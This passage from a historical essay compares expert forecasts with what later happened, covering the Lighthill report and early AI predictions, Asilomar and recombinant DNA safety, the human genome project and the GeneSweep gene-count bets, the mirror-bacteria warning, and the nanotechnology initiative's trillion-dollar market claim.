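Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh research group, objected to Lighthill's procedure. Lighthill's list of about fifty people included McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth four, but Michie said Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work without asking for their opinions. Michie also compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds, and that AI was trying to find its own equivalent of aerodynamics.

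McCarthy made a similar point in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that Lighthill's three categories left no room for the field's main activity, the study of problem solving independently of applications and of brains. He also acknowledged that inventors of supposedly general methods had wrongly predicted in print that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain dates. He judged the research only "moderately successful" so far.

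### How Lighthill's forecast turned out

Lighthill was right about the main question within his chosen period. By 2000, nobody had built a general learning system of the kind he described. Speech recognition, computer vision and robotics grew into largely separate specialities, and the commercial expert systems of the 1980s that worked did so because they contained detailed knowledge of one subject.

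He was less reliable on particular tasks. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He thought it discouraging that chess programs had reached only the standard of English county club players after 25 years of work. In 1997, at the end of his forecast period, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

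The defenders misjudged chess too. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that programs would do better by 1978. He expected that programs would need to be given the patterns strong players recognise before they could play at master level, but they reached that level in the 1980s mainly by searching more positions.

Sutherland's reply looks better over the longer period. The general-purpose programs of the 2020s learn from huge bodies of text, which is roughly what Lighthill had doubted anyone would achieve before 2000. They use artificial neural networks, which Lighthill had placed under brain modelling and thought worth studying, but he did not predict in his report that these would produce the general systems he thought so remote.

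An archive note published with Lighthill's report says the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, lasting almost a decade. The next attempt at a large programme began with a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the government's Alvey Programme. *Comments on Martin Lam's Article* says that Flowers commissioned Lighthill after reading a draft of the council's own policy review, which proposed more support for machine intelligence. Lighthill's report never went to the full council, so the policy of increased support formally stood. The damage seems to have come from the report's reputation. Lighthill had backed two of his three categories and declined to look past 2000, but many readers treated his report as a verdict on AI as a whole.

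### Two surveys of the specialists

The letters Lighthill received were not typical of the field. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll, which Michie published in *Nature* in February 1973. One question asked how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

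The 20-year group was wrong, since no such system existed in 1992. The middle answer points to about 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is more accurate than any of the founders' forecasts, but the answers were coarse, and people still disagree about whether today's programs meet the description. Michie gave almost no details of how the 67 respondents were chosen or how the questions were worded, and he wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. Still, surveying a group produced much more cautious dates than letters from enthusiasts did.

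The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of respondents called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The answers can't be scored because the question gave no date. In June 1972 a workshop at Villa Serbelloni in Italy had discussed related dangers, including cities' dependence on computer networks that people could no longer fully understand or control. Michie mentions possible remedies such as auditing programs. According to the history *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, the participants advised postponing action until AI had advanced.

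Four researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute asked questions that were easier to check. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) used a Delphi survey of 41 experts to estimate when 21 hypothetical AI products would arrive. In the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1974) gave the expected prototype dates for nine of them. The table compares these dates with what happened. The verdicts are approximate because some product descriptions were vague.

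| Product | Prototype expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | The FBI had a prototype fingerprint reader in the 1970s | On time |
| Industrial robot with hand-eye coordination | About 1980 | Camera-guided robots were handling parts by about 1980 | On time |
| Order taker that answers spoken questions | About 1980 | Research prototypes answered spoken questions about flights from about 1990 | Late |
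| Diagnosis from data taken directly from patients | About 1980 | In 2018 US regulators authorised a system that detects one eye disease without a doctor reading the images | Late |
| Player that can learn any new game | 1980 | In 2017 a single program taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules | Late |
| Tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s | Language models came close in the 2020s | Late |
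| System that monitors incoming data and draws its own conclusions | Early 1980s | Language models made this practical in the 2020s | Late |
| Typewriter that takes normal speech as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997; accuracy neared that of people in the late 2010s | Late |
| Computer-controlled artificial hearts, livers, lungs and other organs | Mid-1980s | Surgeons implanted an artificial heart meant to be permanent in 1982, but no machine permanently replaces a liver or lungs | Not in full |

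Of the nine products, two came on time, six came roughly ten to forty years late, and one has never fully arrived. The experts were therefore right that a product would appear in eight of nine cases, but right about the date in only two. This fits well with Fye's finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

A parallel workshop was no more accurate. Members of a local engineering society were asked to imagine advising a company on its first products, and agreed that all nine were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. By 1989 customers could buy only the fingerprint systems and the camera-guided robots.

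Firschein and colleagues wrote that they were aware of a tendency to overestimate the near future and underestimate the more distant one. A critic had told them that AI researchers were like a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of getting to the moon. Their article also lists things nobody knew how to do, including picking out words in continuous speech and working out what "it" refers to in a sentence. The forecast of a typewriter for normal speech within about a decade depended on solving the first of these. The experts had seen programs succeed with 50 or 100 words and probably underestimated how far these were from handling ordinary conversation.

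The survey also had weaknesses. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and some experts who disagreed with the approach replied half-heartedly. Most participants rated their own expertise as moderate, so the organisers could not easily give more weight to the people who knew most.

### The warning of 1984

Over periods of ten to 25 years, the sceptical reviewers were more accurate than the people building the machines, but they had a simpler task. ALPAC and Lighthill had only to judge that existing methods would not soon deliver what their promoters had promised, and Lighthill did this partly by comparing old predictions with results. The Dartmouth founders and Firschein's experts had to guess when somebody would solve problems that nobody yet understood. The reviewers' method cannot be used to predict when a better approach will appear.

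By 1984 some AI researchers had become sceptical. Expert systems were attracting heavy investment, Japan had a large "Fifth Generation" computer project, and the US military was funding AI through its Strategic Computing programme. At that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel led by Drew McDermott of Yale discussed what would happen if these efforts disappointed their backers. McDermott described a worst case in which, within about five years, the military programme and the start-up companies failed, the Japanese project made no progress, and funding disappeared.

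Much of McDermott's worst case came true. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending soon afterwards, and Japan's project ended in the early 1990s with little commercial effect. But McDermott gave no probability and did not present the worst case as a prediction, so the panel deserves only partial credit for a forecast. The panel's task was also easier than predicting an invention. Funders had already lost patience with machine translation after 1966 and with British AI after 1973, and the panel only had to suppose that they would do so again.

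## Gene technology workshops, from Asilomar in 1975 to the genome and after

In the 1970s molecular biologists had to judge how dangerous their own laboratory work was. Within five years they had experimental results to check that judgement against, unlike the AI researchers in Michie's 1972 poll. Biologists later estimated the cost of sequencing the human genome, bet on how many genes it contained, and made promises about what sequencing it would do for medicine.

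### Matching containment to guessed risk

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague warned him that genes from a tumour virus could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1974 several laboratories could make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. That July, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria.

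The pause lasted until about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. Fredrickson was not neutral, since he had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, while it turned the meeting's conclusions into rules. Berg chose the final guest list. David Baltimore opened the meeting by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

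According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the meeting adopted two principles: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. But nobody had measured the risks. Three working groups sorted experiments into classes by imagining what could go wrong, for example that a gene might make a harmless bacterium produce a toxin or help it spread to new places. The group on DNA from complex organisms placed "shotgun" experiments, which put random pieces of an organism's whole genome into bacteria, in the highest class. It worried most about mammals, because their DNA seemed more likely to hide viruses that infect people. Fredrickson calls the group's assignment of containment to these classes arbitrary.

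The published statement set out four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. It also called for biological containment, meaning the use of bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For mammalian DNA it required moderate physical containment and a weakened host, which did not yet exist. The participants agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the facilities then available.

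One dissenter influenced the animal virus group's result. The group at first proposed letting most work go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis of the NIH wrote a minority report on his own, asking everyone to wait for safer carriers. A day later the group issued an amended report, supported by all eight signatories, that endorsed biological as well as physical containment. In a Delphi survey, the median might have hidden his view.

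On the last morning the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight, and the participants argued about it until lunch. Four or five people voted against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, objected that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for US federally funded laboratories.

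The participants knew more about genes than about disease. When Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they probably all had too little. A French participant regretted the absence of ecologists. The organisers asked speakers to say little about benefits, and participants did not formally discuss an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which wanted the public involved before research resumed. The meeting also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. James Lewis (2009) argues that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to containment, a question that science could in principle answer. That seems right, but it also makes Asilomar weak evidence of how well experts judge a technology's wider effects.

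### Falmouth and the tests

In June 1977 about fifty scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether inserted DNA could turn E. coli K-12 into an organism that causes epidemics. Most recombinant DNA experiments used this strain, which came from a patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since.

They had evidence that had been unavailable to Asilomar's participants, or that those participants had not had time to absorb. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it disappeared from their guts within days. Researchers had also given K-12 genes that help other bacteria cause disease, including genes from the bacterium that causes dysentery, and it had not become dangerous. A bacterium needs many genes working together to infect people and spread between them, so a single random insert was very unlikely to supply what K-12 lacked.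 Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had argued in 1974 for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee proposed. He had spent the intervening years building a weakened strain, and that work persuaded him that K-12 was safe.

The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that the participants had unanimously agreed that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic organism. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then tested something close to a worst case. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection in a high-security laboratory. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria had not infected the animals. Critics replied in *Nature* that some of the purified recombinant DNA, with two copies of the virus joined end to end, had infected mice when injected. This qualified the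 result, although the DNA was much less infectious than the virus itself.

The NIH issued formal guidelines in 1976, relaxed them at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s had exempted most work with E. coli K-12. By then the scientists behind the 1974 pause were saying that they had acted on conjecture, without evidence that the experiments were hazardous.

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that Gorbach's summary overstated the agreement at Falmouth. Participants largely agreed about the risk of epidemics, but some thought that K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, or harm a laboratory worker without starting an epidemic. Several wrote to the NIH to say so. The summary circulated in 1977, while Congress was considering laws to control the research, but the full proceedings appeared only in 1978. Wright thinks biologists used the conclusion about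 epidemics to settle a broader political argument.

Wright has the stronger case on whether the summary was fair, because a reader in Congress would have thought that the experts had ruled out more than they had. Defenders can point out that the objectors mostly accepted the conclusion about epidemics, and that the polyoma experiments addressed harm to individuals. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis had also made a case that did not depend on Falmouth. He argued that bacteria in the gut had long been exposed to DNA from dead human cells, so many such combinations had probably already occurred naturally, and that a modified laboratory strain would lose out to wild ones. The conclusion has held up for almost fifty years, though that does not show that the summary was fair.

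At Asilomar, too, the main hazards turned out to be much smaller than the participants feared. They had allowed for this, writing in their statement that many of the dangers might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected, and that standards should be strict at first and change with the evidence. They also warned of serious problems when industry used the technique on a large scale. The nearest case came in 1989, when a contaminated food supplement killed dozens of people. The manufacturer had used engineered bacteria, but it had also reduced its filtering, and investigators never established that the engineering was to blame. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by the absence of disasters since. This is reasonable as a defence of the decision, because the participants could not have known the outcome, but the accuracy of their risk estimates can only be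 judged by what happened.

### Three billion dollars and fifteen years

In May 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, one of the more cautious participants at Asilomar, invited about a dozen biologists to the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he was chancellor. They discussed whether to read the whole human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. They thought it could be done but disagreed about whether it was worth doing. In March 1986 the US Department of Energy, which studied how radiation damages genes, held a larger workshop in Santa Fe, where the participants were more enthusiastic. Around this time Walter Gilbert, who had shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA, gave the widely remembered cost estimate of a dollar a letter, or $3 billion.

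Many biologists feared that the project would take money from smaller ones. The National Research Council appointed a committee that included sceptics and made one of them, Bruce Alberts, its chair. In its consensus report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), the committee recommended spending $200 million a year for about fifteen years, which also comes to $3 billion. It advised mapping the genome and developing cheaper methods before sequencing human DNA on a large scale, and studying simpler organisms alongside the human genome.

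The American project formally began in October 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. The international partners announced in April 2003 that they had finished, more than two years early, and American spending came to about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The forecast was very good by the standards of this history, but the American total leaves out foreign contributions, including the British centre that produced nearly a third of the sequence. The finished sequence also covered only about 92% of the genome, because the remaining stretches were too repetitive for the methods of the time. Another consortium published the missing 8% in 2022.

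Gilbert's estimate of the price per letter was much less accurate than the total. Reading a letter to the final standard cost about $10 in 1990 and about nine cents by 2002. The project still spent nearly $3 billion because much of the money went to maps, new methods, other organisms and the expensive early letters. The budget was a plan as well as a prediction, and Congress carried it out by funding the project each year. The managers also had some freedom in deciding what counted as finished.

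An engineering target with committed funds is easier to forecast for other reasons too. The genome's size was known, so managers could count the letters they had read and work out how fast they needed to go. Existing methods worked but had to become cheaper. When the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome sooner, the public project could speed up by spending faster. Committed funds had also helped the 1964 space panel, but Japan's Fifth Generation computer project showed that money alone is not enough.

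### Betting on the number of genes

The same community did much worse at guessing how many genes the human genome would contain. In May 2000, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, the British scientist Ewan Birney opened GeneSweep, a betting pool on the number of genes that carry instructions for making proteins. According to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, more than 460 people had placed bets by April 2003. Cristianini and Hahn report that a bet cost $1 in 2000, $5 in 2001 and $20 in 2002, because each year's new data made the question easier.

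Surviving tallies of the bets differ. The Foresight Institute's *Gene scientists bet on size of human genome* repeated an early count from the *New York Times* of 228 bets, with a mean of 62,598 and a highest bet of 200,000. In May 2003, UCT News' *Gene fever sweeping the world* gave 165 bets, with a mean of 61,170 and a highest bet of 153,478. Both give the lowest bet as 27,462, which is higher than the winning bet, so neither tally is complete. The means are still close enough to show that the average bettor expected about 60,000 genes.

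Lee Rowen, who sequenced genes at a Seattle institute, won with a bet of 25,947 genes. The latest estimate was then about 24,800, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity, and only a handful of entrants had bet below 30,000. Cristianini and Hahn think even the winning bet was almost certainly about 3,000 too high. Today's estimate is around 20,000, so Rowen's bet was about 30% too high and the average bet was about three times as high as today's estimate.

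The biochemistry blog Sandwalk (2007) objects that people exaggerate how wrong the experts were, since many of the bets fell between 40,000 and 50,000. This is fair to the typical bettor, because a few very high guesses pull up a mean, but those bets were still more than double today's figure. Better evidence was already available. In 2000, the Progress Educational Trust's *Scientists place bets on human genes* reported that extrapolating from the parts of the genome already sequenced gave about 35,000 to 40,000 genes. A French team estimated 28,000 to 34,000 in the same year by comparing human DNA with that of a pufferfish, and one of its members, Olivier Jaillon, became a runner-up in the pool.

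Averaging many guesses helps only when some are too high and others too low. In GeneSweep, nearly everyone guessed too high, probably because biologists expected a complicated animal to need far more genes than a simple one. They already knew that a roundworm had about 19,000 genes, roughly the current estimate for people. The betting pool had a clear question, a record of bets and a winner that outsiders could check, but bettors gave single numbers instead of probabilities, so the record doesn't show how confident they were.

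### Promises about medicine

In June 2000 President Bill Clinton and the project's leaders announced a rough draft of the human genome at the White House. Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. In a 2001 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Francis Collins, who led the American public project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick gave dates for several developments. Most of these predictions are close to being checkable, unlike Clinton's promise.

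| Forecast by Collins and McKusick | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a person's risk for as many as a dozen common diseases | 2010 | Companies were selling such tests by 2007, but most predicted little |
| Routine genetic tests to choose drugs for many conditions | 2020 | Routine for a few drugs, such as the HIV medicine abacavir |
| New gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | Some progress, but the most important new diabetes drugs came from research on hormones |
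| A molecular profile of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Common for some cancers in rich countries; most patients still received other treatment |

In 2010, ten years after the White House announcement, Nina Paynter and colleagues reported that a score built from 101 genetic variants predicted heart disease no better than standard risk factors and family history. They had followed more than 19,000 American women for about twelve years. Collins wrote in *Nature* the same year that the genome project's effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest. He argued that people tend to overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones, much as Firschein's AI experts had said of themselves in 1974.

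By about 2020 the results were mixed. Researchers had used genetic findings to develop a new class of cholesterol drugs, and doctors could diagnose many previously unexplained rare diseases. Yet John Marquart and colleagues estimated in 2018 that only about 8% of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes, and that about 5% would benefit. In a 2019 essay the physicians Michael Joyner and Nigel Paneth argued that the promised transformation of ordinary medicine had not happened. Some benefits may just have been slow to arrive. In 2023, for example, regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease that targets a gene whose role researchers had found by scanning many people's genomes.

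Both sides have a point, because the forecasters were often right about the kind of benefit but wrong about how soon it would come and how many patients it would reach. The field's funding depended partly on such hopes, which may explain some of the optimism. Biology experts do not always expect things too soon, and Japan's forecast for cloned livestock was too late. But the genome project's promoters had a firm plan for reading the sequence and none for turning it into cures. In 2020 scientists at the genome research institute published ten "bold predictions" that can be checked in 2030, including one that doctors would no longer meet genetic variants whose meaning they could not predict.

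### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms throughout. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) described them as still strictly hypothetical.

According to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* in *MIT Technology Review*, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met at an earlier workshop, in February 2019, and spent four days choosing ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Making mirror bacteria was a leading candidate. Later that year, the article reports, Open Philanthropy began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study the biosecurity risks.

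In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning in *Science* alongside a technical report of almost 300 pages. The warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the researchers had hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria posed a major risk.

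Adamala and colleagues argued that immune systems might miss mirror bacteria because they recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead. They could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as ordinary E. coli can. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. The group gave no probability, but concluded that it could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

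Some members spoke more confidently elsewhere. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak called it "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that normally attack bacteria. The biochemist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American, for *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that he expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural bacteria and struggle to survive. The two claims are compatible, because bacteria that resist viruses could still fail to get enough food.

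Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss mirror life, according to The Debrief. More than 125 people attended a workshop that October, where they discussed how to govern mirror-life research, not whether it should ever happen, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear red lines and a global forum. At a 2026 panel, Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

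The most informative document is the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop in September 2025. Karl Thompson, a member of the planning committee, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing and that views on the threat varied. Romy Chakraborty thought it too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk. Ellington, despite his doubts about survival, suggested that a mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, might be a red line. Others thought major technical hurdles could lie between a mirror ribosome and a living cell.

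These meetings are not independent confirmations of the warning. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit with eleven of the warning's signatories on its advisory committee, requested and paid for the National Academies workshop. It also helped pay for the October workshop and provides the secretariat for a policy group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. That group was still preparing its recommendations in mid-2026. The fund's involvement does not make the warning wrong, and the National Academies published the disagreements in full.

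Outsiders can test some of the warning's claims without making a mirror cell. Experiments have already shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally helps to trigger antibodies. Researchers could expose animals or laboratory-grown tissue to more mirror components and measure how quickly the immune system responds, as participants in the National Academies workshop proposed. If someone makes a mirror bacterium before December 2034, the forecast that mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" will have put the danger too far off. If nobody has made one by then, that will be little evidence of the experts' foresight, because they are trying to prevent it. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* puts most estimates at one to three decades, but quotes the geneticist George Church, who signed the warning, as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published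 work.

By contrast, nobody can safely test the central claims about whether mirror bacteria would survive in soil, infect many species, or overcome antibiotics and other countermeasures, and the warning is meant to stop anyone from trying. Asilomar's participants could set strict rules and loosen them as results came in, because K-12 already existed and researchers could feed it to mice. With mirror bacteria, the decisive experiment would create the hazard. Adamala and colleagues wrote that compelling evidence could change their recommendation, but they did not say what evidence would be enough.

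## Nanotechnology workshops and what became of their forecasts, 1999 to 2023

Nanotechnology means making and using materials and devices with parts between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is nearly 100,000 nanometres thick. At this scale, size alone can change how a material behaves. Very small gold particles, for example, look red.

In January 1999 scientists from universities, companies and US government laboratories met for three days to discuss what the government should do about nanotechnology. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), chaired the group of federal agencies that organised the workshop. He edited its report, *Nanotechnology Research Directions* (National Science and Technology Council, 1999), with Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard and Paul Alivisatos, a chemist at Berkeley. The report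 recommended a national initiative that would roughly double federal spending on nanotechnology from about $255 million a year.

The editors wrote that the report reflected the consensus of the workshop and contributions that researchers sent in afterwards. Workshop reports don't usually claim consensus, and the procedure gave weaker grounds for the claim than a National Academies study would have. The officials who wanted the programme ran the workshop and edited the report, and many of the experts worked in the field it would fund.

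According to *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco 2023), Roco made his proposal at the White House on 10 March 1999, six weeks after the workshop and six months before the report came out. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and the White House asked Congress for $495 million for its first year, nearly double the existing spending. That August Roco became chair of the committee that ran it. By 2023 the government had spent about $40 billion. Roco also reviewed the results after ten years and again after twenty, so he was grading forecasts that he had edited and that had justified a programme he ran.

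Most of the 1999 forecasts had no dates. The editors wrote that nanotechnology could make supersonic passenger flight affordable, increase computer storage a millionfold, and provide entirely new ways to deliver drugs and genes. The last of these has happened. The Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines carry genetic instructions into cells inside fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide. Supersonic passenger flight ended in 2003, when Concorde stopped flying, and no airline has resumed it. The boldest forecast was that nanotechnology would matter at least as much in the twenty-first century as antibiotics, the integrated circuit and plastics together had in the twentieth. Nobody can check that for decades, and it isn't clear how anyone would even then.

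### A trillion dollars by 2015

In 2001 Roco and his colleague William Sims Bainbridge published the report of a second NSF workshop, on the social effects of nanotechnology. It contained the field's best-known forecast. Roco restated it that August in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2001), writing that products "affected by nanotechnology" would be worth about $1 trillion a year in 10 to 15 years. He attributed the estimate to information supplied by industry.

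This forecast included an amount and a date, but it could not be checked because nobody had said how much nanotechnology a product needed to count.

In early 2014 the NSF announced that the forecast had come true two years early (*Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, Lab Manager). Lux Research, a market research firm, had put worldwide revenue from products that use nanotechnology at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. The NSF and the initiative's coordination office had paid for part of the study. Roco later gave the 2013 figure as $1,190 billion.

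Michael Berger had already objected to this way of counting in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*. He quoted a report by the consultancy Cientifica, whose market figure was the total value of products containing nanomaterials. In the report's example, a $100 dose of a drug containing ten cents' worth of nanomaterial added the full $100 to the figure. Lux used the same approach, so a Chevrolet with one component containing nanoparticles counted at the price of the whole car. Berger pointed out that the American pigment market, at $2 billion or $3 billion a year, was measured by sales of pigments, not by the price of everything that contained them.

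Roco argues in his defence that the value of the tiny components is hard to separate from that of the device they sit in, and that he counts only products that could not exist or compete without them. This argument works well for a modern phone, which is useless without its chips, but badly for the car.

Two other figures show how much market estimates depend on the definition of nanotechnology sales. UPI's *Nano World* (2006) reported Lux's finding that products using nanotechnology sold for 11% more on average than comparable products without it. If that premium had held in 2013, buyers would have paid about $118 billion of the $1,190 billion for the nanotechnology itself. This is a rough guide, because a chip improved by nanotechnology may sell for the same price as the old one. O'Neal (2011), in *Auxiliary Information on 2011 Testimony*, estimated worldwide nanotechnology sales at $11.6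 billion in 2009, rising to about $26 billion in 2015. Roco's figure for 2009 was about $250 billion, more than twenty times as much.

### Whether the counting changed

The table shows the figures Roco published in 2023 and the growth rates calculated from them. The last column shows revenue divided by $500,000.

| Year | World revenue | Growth per year since the previous row | Workers, according to Roco | Revenue ÷ $500,000 |
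|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $30 billion | – | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2010 | $335 billion | 27% | 660,000 | 670,000 |
| 2013 | $1,190 billion | 53% | 2.38 million | 2.38 million |
| 2020 | $3,000 billion | 14% | 6 million | 6 million |

Roco describes growth of about 25% a year over the whole period. At that rate, $335 billion in 2010 would have become about $654 billion in 2013. The reported figure for 2013 is nearly twice that, and growth then fell to 14% a year.

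The counting method changed between the first two rows. The National Research Council's review of the initiative, *A Matter of Size* (2006), describes Lux's estimates for 2004. Lux separated established nanotechnology, made by processes that manufacturers had used for decades, from emerging nanotechnology. Of the $158 billion total, 92% came from established nanotechnology, including chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, and less than $13 billion came from emerging products. Lux's count of emerging products did not pass $30 billion, the amount Roco gives for 2000, until 2005. The figure for 2000 must therefore come from a different count, and the growth rate from 2000 to 2010 means little.

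There is no sign that Lux changed its rule between 2010 and 2013, when revenue jumped, but the rule allowed large jumps. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, Lux expected chips made by new processes to dominate revenue in the years up to 2009. If a manufacturer replaces the old chip in a $500 phone with a $20 chip made by one of these processes, the full price of the phone counts as nanotechnology revenue, although the buyer pays the same as before.

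The total probably also counts the chip twice. *Nanotechnology in the Energy Sector* (Flynn, 2012) lists Lux's figures for 2009 by stage: $1 billion for raw nanomaterials, $27 billion for intermediate goods such as chips and coatings, and $223 billion for finished products. These add up to $251 billion, which matches the "quarter of a trillion" in *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011). If Lux added the three stages, it counted the $20 chip once when the phone maker bought it and again as part of the phone. Flynn's projection for 2015 puts about a fifth of all revenue in the first two stages. Taking a fifth off the 2013 figure would leave about $950 billion, so the industry might not have reached $1 trillion until 2014, still within the deadline.

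Lux projected in 2012 that the three stages would total about $2.4 trillion in 2015. Steady growth to that figure from $251 billion in 2009 implies about $1.14 trillion in 2013, very close to what Lux reported for that year. Either Lux forecast the market well or it built the same assumptions into the forecast and the count, and an outsider would need the underlying data to tell which. The National Research Council committee had tried and failed to verify the basis of Lux's 2004 estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (June 2015), a briefing for lawmakers, still described revenue and market-share data for nanotechnology as unavailable.

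Lux Research's earlier forecasts had mixed results. In 2004 it predicted $292 billion for 2009, and the eventual count was not far below that. It also predicted $2.6 trillion for 2014, which would have required revenue to more than double in the year after 2013. After the financial crisis, Lux cut its projection for 2015 by 21%, to $2.5 trillion (*Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth*, 2009). Its projections for 2014 and 2015 were both more than double the NSF's $1 trillion.

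In a talk about the next decade, *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, Roco (2012) gave figures of $3 trillion in revenue and 6 million workers for 2020 and labelled both an extrapolation. In 2023 he gave the same two numbers and labelled them a survey. The American revenue figure did fall, from $1 trillion to $750 billion, so there may have been some new work. But revenue in 2013 was already nearly twice what steady growth of 25% a year would have given, so a survey that exactly matches the old extrapolation needs more explanation than Roco provides.

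The workforce figures can't confirm the revenue figures because they were calculated from them. Roco states that he assumed one worker for every $500,000 of revenue, the same ratio he used in 2001 to turn $1 trillion into 2 million workers. Any error in revenue therefore produces a proportional error in the number of workers. Lux counted jobs that nanotechnology had "impacted" but not necessarily created. In 2012 it reported 540,000 such jobs in American manufacturing for 2010, compared with Roco's figure of 220,000 American workers for that year. Nanowerk quotes the Cientifica report as attributing to the NSF a forecast of more than 200 million workers. The actual forecast was 2 million.

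The trillion-dollar forecast came true on time under the definition its supporters adopted, but it was off by a factor of several hundred if only the nanomaterials are counted. Because the forecasters had not chosen a definition in advance, neither result is strong evidence of how well they could predict.

### Four generations of products

Roco also told the Council's committee that products would arrive in four overlapping generations, each more complex than the one before. The fourth was to consist of molecular nanosystems, in which each molecule has a particular structure and function.

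| Generation | Examples | Expected from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive nanostructures | Coatings, nanoparticles | About 2001 | On sale, for example in sunscreens and stain-resistant fabrics |
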